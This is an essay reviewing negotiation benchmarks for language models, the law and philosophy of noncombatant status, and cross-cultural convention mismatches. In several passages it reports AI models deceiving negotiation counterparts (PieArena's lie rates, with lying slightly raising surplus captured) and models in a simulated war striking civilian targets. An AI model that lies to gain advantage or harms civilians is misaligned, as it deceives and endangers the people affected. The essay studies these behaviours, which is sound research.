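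Most benchmarks count how many deals a model reaches, how much surplus the deals create or how much of it the model captures. Suppose a lamp's owner would sell it for 60 euros or more and a buyer would pay up to 100, but neither knows the other's limit. Two possible prices would score as follows:

| | Price of 62 | Price of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deal reached** | Yes | Yes |
| **Surplus created** | 40 | 40 |
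| **Seller's gain** | 2 (5%) | 20 (50%) |
| **Buyer's gain** | 38 (95%) | 20 (50%) |

A benchmark that counts deals or adds up surplus gives both prices the same score, while one that measures the buyer's share gives 62 a much higher one. None of these scores shows whether both people would consider the price fair.

The buyer and seller can't tell that a price of 80 splits the surplus equally, because each knows only one of the limits. They are more likely to judge whether it is fair by things they can both see, such as what similar lamps cost. The buyer may feel cheated at 80 if the shop next door sells the same lamp for 62, and the seller may feel insulted if it normally costs 95. A test of fairness would have to measure what each expects and what each thinks the other expects.

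### Similar totals, different conduct

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. Each player also has a private value for chips of each other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour in exchange for some of another, and the other two decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each player earns the amount by which their chips have risen in value.

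The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States to play in groups of three, with two, three or four colours. Each group played two games, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 offers. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro and of *Bayesian agents*. A Bayesian agent considers every set of values the other players might have and rules out those that their acceptances and refusals contradict. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any offer that leaves it better off.

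These are the results with three colours. The first column compares the players' total gains with the most they could have gained together without leaving anyone worse off.

| | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | Chips given for each chip received, accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| **GPT-4o** | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
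| **Bayesian agents** | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The difference between people and GPT-4o in total surplus could easily be chance, and the same was true with two and four colours. But they traded very differently. People typically offered one chip for one chip, while GPT-4o gave about seven chips for every four it received. The other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of its offers, so it often traded early and then lacked the chips for a better trade later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave. The other players often refused, but the trades that went through earned the proposers far more.

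Qian and colleagues attribute the one-for-one offers to a fairness norm. The players were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect, and some said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But one-for-one trades don't usually give both sides the same gain. Suppose Ada values red chips at 20 cents and blue ones at 90, while Ben values blue at 20 cents and red at 25. If she gives him five red chips for five blue ones, she gains $3.50 and he gains 25 cents. Both can see that the numbers of chips match, but neither can see the other's gain. If people do follow a norm here, it is about the part of the trade that everyone can observe, as one would expect of a convention.

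Players may also have traded one chip for one because it was easy. They reported no more mental effort with four colours than with two, which suggests that they used a simple rule. In descriptions of their strategies, 112 answers mentioned profit and only 56 mentioned collaboration. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered exactly one chip for one chip about 90 percent of the time. Judged by that ratio alone, they would be among the fairest traders in the study, but they may only have been choosing the simplest offer. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing players how much the chips are worth to each other. Players who care about fairness should then move towards equal gains, while those saving effort should keep trading one for one.

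The models' generosity is just as hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues instructed them to make as much money as possible and not to propose losing trades. But with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents when others accepted its offers, so some of its apparent concessions were probably mistakes. The researchers suggest that training on cooperative conversations may also have made the models too accommodating. No group mixed people with models, so the experiment can't show how people would treat such a model. The researchers warn that people who recognise one may bargain harder.

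### What four newer benchmarks reward

Four other studies test models on their own or against people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) had models haggle with one another over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgoraBench, in which the seller may be deceptive, hold a monopoly or have a bad reputation. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a business school's negotiation courses and also had students bargain with GPT-5. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which replaces the opponent with a program whose limit and strategy the researchers know exactly.

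| | Task | Models | Main result | What it measures about expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bergemann and colleagues** | 15,000 price negotiations between models | 5, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 captured 77% of the surplus as seller and 47% as buyer | Nothing |
| **AgoraBench** | Buying from a model in nine kinds of market | 5 older GPT and Gemini models | Its score matched people's preferences better than profit did (0.80 against 0.68) | Which result people prefer for the buyer |
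| **PieArena** | Property, hiring, service and licensing deals | 13, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus from trained students in a price negotiation | A reputation score from a model acting as judge |
| **TERMS-Bench** | Price negotiations with a simulated opponent | 13, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | All but one closed at least 95% of possible deals, but these 12 captured from 52% to 69% of the surplus | The model's beliefs about the opponent's limit, urgency and stance |

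Hard bargaining raises a model's score on most of these measures. In the study by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 opened at about three times its own minimum when selling, then conceded fast enough to close 96 percent of possible deals. The prompts for all the models recommended ambitious opening offers. o3 captured 88 percent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68 percent from another copy of itself. For the lamp, those shares would mean prices of about 95 and 87 euros. Bergemann and colleagues call this price discrimination and count it as a skill. A buyer might call it unfair if she learned that her neighbour had paid eight euros less for the same lamp only because his agent bargained better.

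As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, captured only 24 percent of the surplus and still closed the fewest deals. Some sellers accepted prices below their own minimum. In negotiations where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 did this 11.5 percent of the time when selling to o3.

The opponents in these tests also have fewer ways to object than people do. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated opponent can hold out for a better price, but it can end the talks only when the current offer would lose it money. Unlike many responders in the ultimatum game, it therefore never gives up a profitable deal over an insulting offer. Negotiating with such an opponent can teach a model how much it can demand, but not when a demand would offend someone.

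AgoraBench comes closer to human judgment. Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which was better, then fitted a score for the buyer to their choices. It adds up three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

score = 1.01 × buyer's share of the surplus + 0.88 × reduction from the asking price + 1.10 × match between the item bought and the item wanted

The score counts the price reduction as a fraction of the largest one possible, which would bring the price down to the seller's cost. Given a negotiation that people preferred and one that they didn't, the score ranks them correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for profit alone and 50 percent for guessing. People evidently cared about getting the right item as well as a good price.

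But this is a preference about the buyer's result. Suppose the lamp's owner first asks for 110 euros, her cost is 60, and the lamp is exactly what the buyer wanted. A price of 80 scores about 2.1, a price of 62 scores about 2.9, and a price of 60 gets the maximum of 3, although the seller gains nothing. A model trained to raise this score would learn to serve its own side well, which is a reasonable aim for an agent but different from finding a price both sides accept as fair.

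PieArena is the only one of the four that measures how an agent behaves towards the other side. A separate language model reads each conversation and judges whether the negotiators lied and what reputation they would earn. Zhu and colleagues checked these judgments against those of human annotators. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40 percent and Grok 4 about 11 percent. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to capture more of the surplus, while models with better reputations than their opponents tended to capture less. Both effects were small, about two percentage points for a typical difference, but they mean that ranking models by their share of the surplus slightly rewards conduct that the judge marked down.

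In a hiring negotiation that covered several terms besides salary, students who had just had extra coaching took 54 percent of the surplus against GPT-5, though that lead could be due to chance. In another job-offer negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87 percent of the possible joint surplus, while pairs of GPT-5 copies achieved 96 percent. These results show that GPT-5 can find deals that benefit both sides, but not whether it would recognise a salary that the candidate considers insulting.

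In TERMS-Bench, the model estimates after each round the opponent's limit, how urgently it needs a deal, and whether it is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Zhang and colleagues found that no leading model's estimates improved over ten rounds. Every model also captured less surplus, by up to six percentage points, when the opponent's messages gave informative clues to its stance than when they gave few. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. These estimates are first-order expectations. The benchmark doesn't measure second-order ones, and its opponent follows a formula, so it has no opinion about what it is owed.

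Training models to improve scores like these would not teach them what others consider fair. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals but lost some of the surplus. Neither stage gave the models information about which prices the other side would regard as fair.

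Researchers rarely try to score fairness directly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) proposed testing whether agents can divide items among three parties without envy, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. Only 4.2 percent of the attempts succeeded, too few to give a usable result. Absence of envy is also a fixed mathematical standard, and the parties might expect something else, such as a larger share for whoever did the work.

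### Do people hold an AI agent to the same convention?

People who let a model bargain for them also need to know how others will judge its offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) studied this with the Krupka-Weber method, which pays people for matching the most common rating. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and the other half read that the person had left the choice to a language model.

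Both groups rated an equal split highest, so people did not expect the model to give a different amount. But they rated eight of the eleven possible divisions lower when the model had chosen them. On a scale from −1 to 1, where neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart, the rating fell by 0.21 for giving away £4 and by 0.20 for giving away £5, the equal split. If people had worried only about a model being selfish, they should not have rated its equal split lower. The result suggests that they also object to leaving such a choice to a machine.

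In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it would be to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to refuse on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse. They found it more appropriate for a person to refuse an offer from a model than one from another person, but the difference was reliable only for offers of more than half the total.

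People objected less when someone turned down a generous offer from a machine than from a person, perhaps because refusing a person's generosity may hurt them, as it can when a guest turns down a meal. Nobody expects to hurt a machine. The experiment did not test this explanation.

People seem to have the same idea of a fair amount for an AI agent as for a person, and to accept the agent's refusal of unfair offers, but they are less willing to approve of the offers it makes. This matters for negotiation benchmarks because a price that a buyer would accept from a person might seem less acceptable from that person's agent. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment in which people demanded more before accepting an offer from a language model. But their own participants only rated hypothetical choices, and they came from two English-speaking countries. The British and American groups also judged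 different games, so we can't use them to compare the two countries.

### When agents trade real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested such agents with real possessions. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold items for employees in its San Francisco office through a marketplace like Craigslist. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 per deal.

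Some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent, and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, more than a tenth of the average price in each case. The people with the weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. If asked whether their prices were fair, they might have said yes, but only because they didn't know what a better agent would have got them. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor test of fairness unless it also told people what they had missed.

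But a stronger model does not always win a larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models, all given the same basic prompt. When both sides used the same model, buyers captured an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Those shares would put the price of the lamp at 84, 80 and 72 euros. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the surplus when selling to other companies' models.

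These divisions look a little like local customs, since a Qwen seller gives away most of the surplus whether it bargains with another Qwen model or one from a different family. It would be a mistake to attribute them to the customs of the countries where the companies are based, because buyers' shares ranged from 53 to 91 percent among Qwen models alone, and the patience that the prompt assigned to each side affected the division far more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu did not test whether the agents expected these divisions from one another. Still, an employer who picks a model for its general ability may also be picking a usual way of dividing the surplus that neither she nor her supplier knows about.

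### Bargaining across cultures

Few benchmarks pair negotiators from different places, even though the societies in the ultimatum experiments made and refused very different offers. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a negotiation agent tested only in English and says its results may not carry over to other languages because strategies vary between cultures. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) brings together agents that represent regional cultures, but they negotiate over contentious topics rather than prices.

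*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) and *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) examine how language affects bargaining between models. Language is only a partial proxy for convention, because people who share a language may bargain by different customs.

Suppose buyers in the invented town of Easton customarily open at half the asking price, while buyers in Weston open close to it. The lamp's owner asks for 110 euros and a buyer offers 55. An Easton seller takes this as a normal opening and lowers the asking price. A Weston seller may take it as an insult and end the conversation, and the two lose a surplus of 40 euros. A benchmark that counts deals would record the failure in Weston but not the reason for it.

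To find the reason, researchers would first have to ask people in each town which opening offers and final prices they consider fair, and what they think the other side considers fair. They could then pair buyers and sellers within and between the towns, with the same limits of 60 and 100 euros. Some people would bargain for themselves and others through a model. If the model is told that the seller is from Weston, its opening offer should move towards what people in Weston expect. People in both towns should speak the same language, so that the model cannot succeed just by reacting to the language of the prompt.

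After each deal, the researchers would ask the buyer and the seller separately whether the price was fair and whether they would deal with each other again. The researchers would then tell each the other's limit and which model had bargained for whom, and ask again. If someone calls 62 euros fair before learning these facts and unfair afterwards, she accepted the price only because she didn't know how the agents had divided the surplus.

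## Who counts as a noncombatant, and is the answer a convention?

Disagreement about who is a noncombatant can do more harm than disagreement about a fair price, because one army may kill people whom the other expected it to spare. Most people think that armies should not deliberately attack those who take no part in the fighting. Philosophers disagree about why, and about whether armies would have this duty if they did not expect it of each other.

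### Mavrodes and single combat

In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), the philosopher George Mavrodes argues that the duty to spare noncombatants depends on a convention. His argument has five steps:

1. *Innocence does not explain the rule.* A barely trained conscript may not understand the war and may want only to go home, while a civilian far from the front may support it eagerly. Enemy soldiers may kill the conscript but not the civilian, so the rule does not separate the guilty from the innocent.
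2. *Countries could settle wars much more cheaply.* Each could send one champion and accept the result of the duel. If both kept to the agreement, one person would die instead of thousands.
3. *Sparing noncombatants is a less ambitious agreement of the same kind.* It replaces unlimited war with a fight between part of one population and part of the other.
4. *The rule binds people once they share it.* Nobody has a duty to drive on the right until others do. In the same way, a side that breaks a working rule of war damages a practice that saves lives now and in later wars.
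5. *Without the practice, the duty lapses.* Suppose a side has a just cause, killing noncombatants would advance it, and the enemy does not observe the rule. Mavrodes thinks that a side that holds back alone would be choosing the greater evil, and finds it hard to believe that it has a duty to do so.

Mavrodes still requires the killing to be in proportion to what it achieves. Frazier (2006), in *In Response to Mavrodes' "Conventions and the Morality of War"*, objects that even with this requirement, almost the only limit on a side's violence would be the amount of destruction its enemy causes.

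Jollimore (2007), in *Terrorism, War, and The Killing of the Innocent*, asks why a rule that exists only to reduce the harm of war should protect noncombatants in particular. If it saved more lives overall to let armies kill children on Tuesdays and Thursdays and forbid them to kill soldiers on those days, Mavrodes would have to prefer that rule. Jollimore also rejects the first step of Mavrodes's argument. He holds that a soldier's reluctance does not make him innocent if he fights for an unjust cause, just as a gangster who sincerely regrets shooting someone is still a murderer.

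Jollimore thinks, against Mavrodes, that the convention explains why soldiers may kill each other rather than why they may not kill civilians. In his view, everyone starts with a right not to be killed, and people who choose to fight accept a convention that suspends this right between them. Children have not accepted it, so they keep the right. If the convention broke down, armies would therefore lose their permission to kill soldiers, whereas for Mavrodes they might gain permission to kill civilians. The account is weakest for conscripts, who may have had to choose between the army and a long prison sentence. Jollimore replies that only an extreme threat would excuse them, but submitting to a threat does not seem like consent to being a target.

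Nathanson (2010), in *Is noncombatant immunity a “mere” convention?*, is closer to Mavrodes in defending the rule by the suffering it prevents. He acknowledges that this seems to reduce the rule to a useful convention that protects civilians only weakly. He replies that the line between combatants and noncombatants is not purely conventional, and that rule utilitarianism, the theory he relies on, is not a form of conventionalism. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would do the most good if people accepted them. A rule can pass that test before anyone follows it, so the duty to spare noncombatants need not end when an enemy breaks the rule.

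### Responsibility instead of uniforms

In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) argues against the distinction between combatants and noncombatants. Its defenders usually hold that soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they threaten others. But if a villain attacks you without any excuse and you fight back, the threat you pose to him does not give him a right to kill you. By the same reasoning, a soldier who defends his country against an invasion does not become a legitimate target just by fighting.

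McMahan and other revisionists hold that people become liable to attack by being responsible for a wrongful threat, whether or not they wear a uniform. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, points out that in a modern industrial country, up to a quarter of the population may work in war-related industries, and many others vote and pay taxes. If the country's war is unjust, many of these people share responsibility for it and, on the revisionist view, could be legitimate targets. Lazar finds this conclusion unacceptable, and notes that terrorists use a parallel argument about the citizens of Western countries. McMahan thinks that civilians are rarely responsible enough to be liable.

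Waldron (2009) observes in *Civilians, Terrorism, and Deadly Serious Conventions* that criticism like McMahan's sometimes leads philosophers back to seeing the rule as a useful convention. On that view, the rule protects some people who have no moral claim to protection, but armies should keep it anyway. A good practical reason to keep it is that if the law let an army decide which enemy civilians were guilty enough to kill, its enemy could do the same, and each side would be judging the other's voters and factory workers in the middle of a war.

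*A Defense of the Traditional War Convention* (Benbaji 2008) defends the equal standing of soldiers without relying on an agreement. Suppose an inspector's negligence has put two train drivers on a collision course, and each can survive only by killing the other. Benbaji thinks each has a right to kill the other, though neither is to blame. He argues that many soldiers are in a similar position, because their leaders created the danger and the soldiers cannot end it by refusing to fight.

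In *War by Agreement* (2019), Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman accept that if states had agreed on nothing, who may be killed would depend on responsibility. But they argue that states have in effect made a contract that benefits them all. Under it, neither side may target noncombatants, and soldiers have the same duties whichever side started the war. Contracts can change people's rights, so these rules replace the ones based on responsibility.

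One objection to this account is that the contract no longer binds a state once another government knowingly starts an unjust war against it. Suppose two neighbours agree that parties must end at midnight, and also that neither will call the police if one runs later. The second promise helps only someone who breaks the first, so honest neighbours would have little reason to make it unless they had no reliable clock and might run late by mistake. Similarly, states have reason to promise each other equal treatment if either might start a war through an honest mistake, such as misreading troop movements at a border, but that reason doesn't extend to a war started knowingly. The victim of such a war might still have to spare enemy civilians for other reasons, and young children would keep their protection because they are not responsible for anything.

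Jollimore and McMahan both give good grounds for protecting a small child, whatever the armies expect of each other. Neither account draws a precise line for people who drive an army's trucks or fill its shells. At least this part of the concept is conventional, because armies could draw the line in several places and civilians on both sides are safer if both armies draw it in the same one.

### The legal category

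Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces of any party. Armies may not attack them directly "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If soldiers are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

Being a noncombatant is a status in Searle's sense. It does not depend on blame, so a baby and a voter who campaigned for the war have the same protection. "Noncombatant" also does not mean quite the same as "civilian". Army medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces, but the enemy may not attack them while they keep to those roles. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds keep them from fighting, are also protected.

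The treaty does not define "a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a definition in its *Interpretive Guidance* (2009), which is influential but not binding. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, describe its three tests. An act must pass all of them:

- *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to hurt a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
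- *Direct causation.* The act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- *Belligerent nexus.* The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

Suppose a civilian drives shells to guns that are firing at enemy troops. The shells are likely to harm those troops, and he is bringing them to help his side do so. His delivery is an integral part of the attack, even though he doesn't fire the guns. He passes all three tests, so the enemy may attack him during the delivery. If he drives the same shells from the factory to a port, for shipment to a warehouse, he is not part of any specific attack, so he fails the second test and keeps his protection.

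The woman who made the shells also does not take a direct part in the fighting. Her work may be indispensable to firing the guns, but the Red Cross does not treat that as decisive. A lookout at an ambush does take a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him, because he is part of the operation itself.

The factory worker is still in danger at work. The factory and the truck are military targets, and an attack on either may lawfully kill the civilians there if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But the enemy may not follow her home and shoot her. A model that learned only that munitions factories are legitimate targets could easily classify their workers as legitimate targets too.

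### Where the parties draw different lines

The United States has not joined Protocol I, and it rejects parts of the Red Cross guidance. The July 2023 version of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also counts some acts that substantially help an enemy to fight or to keep fighting. The two documents agree about clear cases but not about some that matter in practice:

| | Red Cross guidance | US manual |
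|---|---|---|
| **Driver bringing shells to guns in action** | Takes a direct part | Takes a direct part |
| **Worker in a distant munitions factory** | Does not | Does not |
| **Person building roadside bombs near where others will plant them** | Usually does not | Takes a direct part |
| **Cook who belongs to an armed group** | Keeps protection unless he also fights | The enemy may attack him as a member |

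The disagreement over the cook is about who counts as a member of an armed group. The Red Cross holds that people in a non-state armed group lose civilian protection for as long as their continuing role in it is to fight. The United States asks whether someone is formally or functionally part of the group, whatever their job. A cook who relied on the Red Cross guidance would wrongly expect American forces not to target him.

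Countries' positions can also converge. According to earlier versions of the manual, the law did not require soldiers to presume that people were civilians. Under the 2023 version, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A model that learned the American position from older documents would now get this point wrong.

Armies have had even less time to form shared expectations about civilians who fight with computers. Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. Its Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, and its organisers posted Russian targets for them to flood with traffic. Many were civilian, such as banks, online pharmacies and food delivery firms. Briefly blocking a pharmacy's website might not do enough harm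 to meet the first test, but disabling a military network probably would.

Saito and colleagues consider three hackers whose attacks would do enough harm. One uses a language model to write an attack program and launches it herself. Another lets an AI agent propose each step but approves every one. Both take a direct part, because a person makes each decision that leads to the harm. The third gives a group of AI agents a broad goal and leaves them to find weaknesses and attack on their own. Saito and colleagues argue that the guidance would class her with weapons designers, whose contribution is indirect, because several steps separate her act from the harm and no people carry out an operation that she could be part of.

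This reading is open to question, because the Red Cross counts laying a mine as direct participation even though the mine may explode months later under someone the mine-layer never saw. Launching the agents could likewise be the attack itself. Saito and colleagues reply that the mine-layer has already determined what the mine will do, while the hacker has given the agents only a goal. They suggest that whether she is participating directly should depend on how much she specified in advance, which current systems for governing AI do not record.

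It is also unclear when she is taking part if she sets up the agents on Monday and they attack on Friday while she is cooking dinner. Saito and colleagues describe the law as a shared way of classifying people that lets enemies both hold back even though they distrust each other. In a case like this, neither side can yet predict how the other will classify the hacker.

### Does one side's breach release the other?

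Under Protocol I, a party must spare civilians even if its enemy does not, and it may not attack enemy civilians in reprisal. Not every country accepts this without exceptions. Britain, for example, reserved a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, under strict conditions. The United States has also objected to the ban on such reprisals.

The ban removes one of the things that could make the rule self-enforcing. Suppose that each side in a war loses 10,000 lives a month if both spare civilians and 30,000 if neither does. A side that attacks civilians while its enemy holds back loses only 5,000 that month. After each month, the war has an even chance of continuing, so it lasts two months on average.

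- *If both sides keep the rule*, each can expect to lose 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 lives.
- *If one side breaks it at once and the other responds in kind from the second month*, the side that broke it loses 5,000 in the first month and can expect to lose another 30,000 after that, or 35,000 in total.
- *If one side breaks it and the other never responds*, the side that broke it can expect to lose only 2 × 5,000 = 10,000.

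If the other side will retaliate, even a selfish government does better to keep the rule, much as in Sugden's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Otherwise, a government gains by breaking the rule unless something else deters it, such as war crimes trials, the loss of allies or soldiers who refuse to obey. Mavrodes might conclude that the duty lapses when there is no such deterrent. But the treaty's drafters treated the duty as owed to the civilians themselves, who have no control over what their army does. Retaliation is also less reliable than in the example, because each side may believe that the other broke the rule first.

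A model that has learned the legal rule may therefore predict that attacks on one side's civilians make attacks on the other side's more likely, but it should not advise a commander that the first attack made the second lawful.

### Why a picture cannot settle the question

A man stands on a roof and talks into a phone as soldiers pass below. He is taking a direct part in hostilities if he is telling gunners where to aim, but not if he is telling his sister to stay indoors. A drone's camera records the same image in both cases. Suppose 5 percent of men who look like this are helping gunners. An image classifier can learn only that such a man has a 5 percent chance of being a target, no matter how many pictures it is trained on. To do better, it would need other information, such as what he said and who was listening.

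A person's status depends on many facts that are hard to see, such as whether he belongs to an armed group, what he does in it, where a truck is going and whether an operation has ended. Two people who look identical can therefore differ in status, and one person's status can change over time. A classifier trained to connect rifles with fighters would also misclassify farmers who carry rifles to protect their animals.

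Armies have created conventions to make status easier to see. Soldiers wear uniforms, medics display the red cross or red crescent, and people who surrender raise their hands or a white flag. These signs are reliable only as long as people use them honestly. If fighters start to dress as farmers, clothes become weaker evidence about everyone in the area, though the law still gives real farmers the same protection. A classifier trained before the change would keep giving clothes the same weight.

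### What happened in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models avoid civilian targets. Copies of one model controlled six fictional countries, which responded to a surprise invasion over 14 one-day turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed list. The list included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets and five that serve both purposes, such as bridges and power stations. Each model played 30 times.

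| Averages per run | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strikes on civilian targets** | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| **Share of runs with at least one** | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| **Civilian strikes in those runs** | 5.2 | about 4.5 | 5.4 |
| **Strikes on dual-use targets** | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

The first row shows the total number of strikes by all six countries. Together they could take up to 252 actions per run, not counting messages, so even Llama 3.1 used fewer than 2 percent of them on civilian targets. Countries choosing at random would have made more than 40 such strikes. Only the difference between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 in the average number of strikes was too large to attribute to chance.

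The third row is the first divided by the second. It shows that the models differed mainly in how often a run included any civilian strikes. Runs that included any had about five on average with each model. Civilian strikes also became more common as the war went on, occurring on 2.5 percent of the first four turns and 25.3 percent of the last five.

This pattern could mean that one country's attack on civilians led others to abandon the rule, which would fit Mavrodes's argument. It could also mean that one ruthless country kept attacking, or that the models became more willing to use any kind of force. The published results don't show which countries made the strikes or in what order. To test the first explanation, researchers could make one country bomb a hospital on the third day of half the runs, and compare how the other countries act with and without the bombing.

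The results show little about whether the models understand who is a civilian, because the list of options already identified the civilian targets. One option was called "Civilian Hospital", with a note that the strike would end emergency care for the area. Another was "Refugee Camp", with a note that it would cause extensive civilian harm. The test measured whether the models would avoid targets that someone else had already classified as civilian.

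It is also hard to tell what the strikes reveal about the models' own judgment. The models were instructed to treat their decisions as if real lives were at stake, but the instructions did not mention the law of war. The invading country was described as prepared to escalate and to face international criticism, so a model that bombed a city may have been following its assigned role. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged aggression, and that the study had no human players for comparison. All three models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

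Drinkall also describes an earlier test in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful orders to attack and recorded how often they refused. That test, too, measures obedience if the order makes clear that the target is unlawful.

To test whether a model can apply the category, researchers would have to leave out the labels and change one fact at a time. They could describe a man who delivers shells by truck and ask whether the enemy may attack him personally when he is driving to guns in action, when he is driving to a port, and when he is taking his children to school a week after his last delivery. They could also ask about the bomb-builder and the cook, once under the Red Cross guidance and once under the American manual. A model that could apply the category would change its answers about those two depending on which document it was given, but would give the same answer under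 both about the driver on his way to the guns.

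## What should a model do when the parties do not share the convention?

A model that can classify an armed group's cook under both the Red Cross guidance and the American manual still has to decide which answer to give when one side follows the guidance and the other follows the manual. The same problem arises, with much less at stake, over dinner invitations. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) lists a norm from Chile that guests may arrive slightly late at social gatherings but should be on time for business meetings. It also lists one from Sudan that guests should be no more than five to ten minutes late, out of respect for the host's preparations.

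### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose Omar, from Sudan, and Carla, from Chile, live in the same city and have started inviting people to dinner. Expectations can fail to match in at least four ways.

- *Neither party knows that there are two conventions.* Omar invites Carla for eight and she arrives at half past. He thinks she is rude, and she wonders why he is so cold. Because each blames the other's character, neither looks for a second convention, and the next dinner goes the same way.
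- *The parties share a convention but dispute its boundary.* Carla invites Diego, a Chilean client, to dinner at her home. She counts the evening as business and he counts it as social. Neither would gain by learning more about Chile. Each thinks the rule is clear, so each may conclude that the other is breaking it knowingly.
- *Only one party knows about the difference.* Omar has read about Chile and tells Carla to come at half past seven, expecting her at eight. This works if she knows nothing about Sudan. If she has secretly read about it, she arrives at half past seven and finds him in the shower. Each then knows the other's convention, but neither knows that the other knows.
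- *There is no convention yet.* Carla's AI agent accepts an invitation while she is asleep. Omar thinks of the agent as a secretary whose "yes" commits her, so he buys the food. Carla thinks of it as an automatic reply that holds the date until she has looked. Both analogies are reasonable, and no established practice favours either.

A model will often be the only party that knows the conventions differ, because it has read about both countries and its user may have read about neither. If it rewrites Carla's messages to suit Omar without telling her, one dinner may go well, but she will be late again the next time she makes her own plans. The model should usually tell her what it has changed and why.

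### Five ways to respond

| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the local convention** | The parties meet in a place whose convention both can identify | They meet online, or the model is wrong about the convention |
| **State one's own convention** | Neither party has noticed the difference | The listener takes the statement as a courtesy |
| **Ask** | The other person knows the answer and can give it freely | Politeness shapes the answer |
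| **Agree on a rule for the occasion** | The boundary is in dispute, or there is no convention | There is no time, or one party cannot afford to object |
| **Choose the less harmful error** | The parties cannot communicate | The mismatch stays hidden and happens again |

Following the local convention is courteous, and the place can serve as a focal point because both parties can see where they are. A video call between Khartoum and Santiago has no shared location to use this way. A model may also be wrong about the local convention, as the ninety-society survey showed.

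Stating one's own convention takes little effort and can make it known to both people. Omar could write, "We sit down at eight, so please come on time." But this works only if the listener takes the words literally, which someone used to taarof may not do.

Asking Diego whether the dinner is business would only reveal his opinion. An agreement works better, because Carla can suggest starting at eight sharp and Diego can accept without deciding what kind of dinner it is. Their agreement won't settle what the next host and client should do. And if Diego badly needs Carla's business, he may accept a rule he thinks is unreasonable.

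### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a guest declines food and a model has to advise the host. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the refusal being ritual. If the host accepts a ritual refusal, the guest goes home hungry, a harm of 4. If the host presses someone who really meant no, the guest may feel forced to eat something she can't, a harm of 10. The right choice does no harm in either case.

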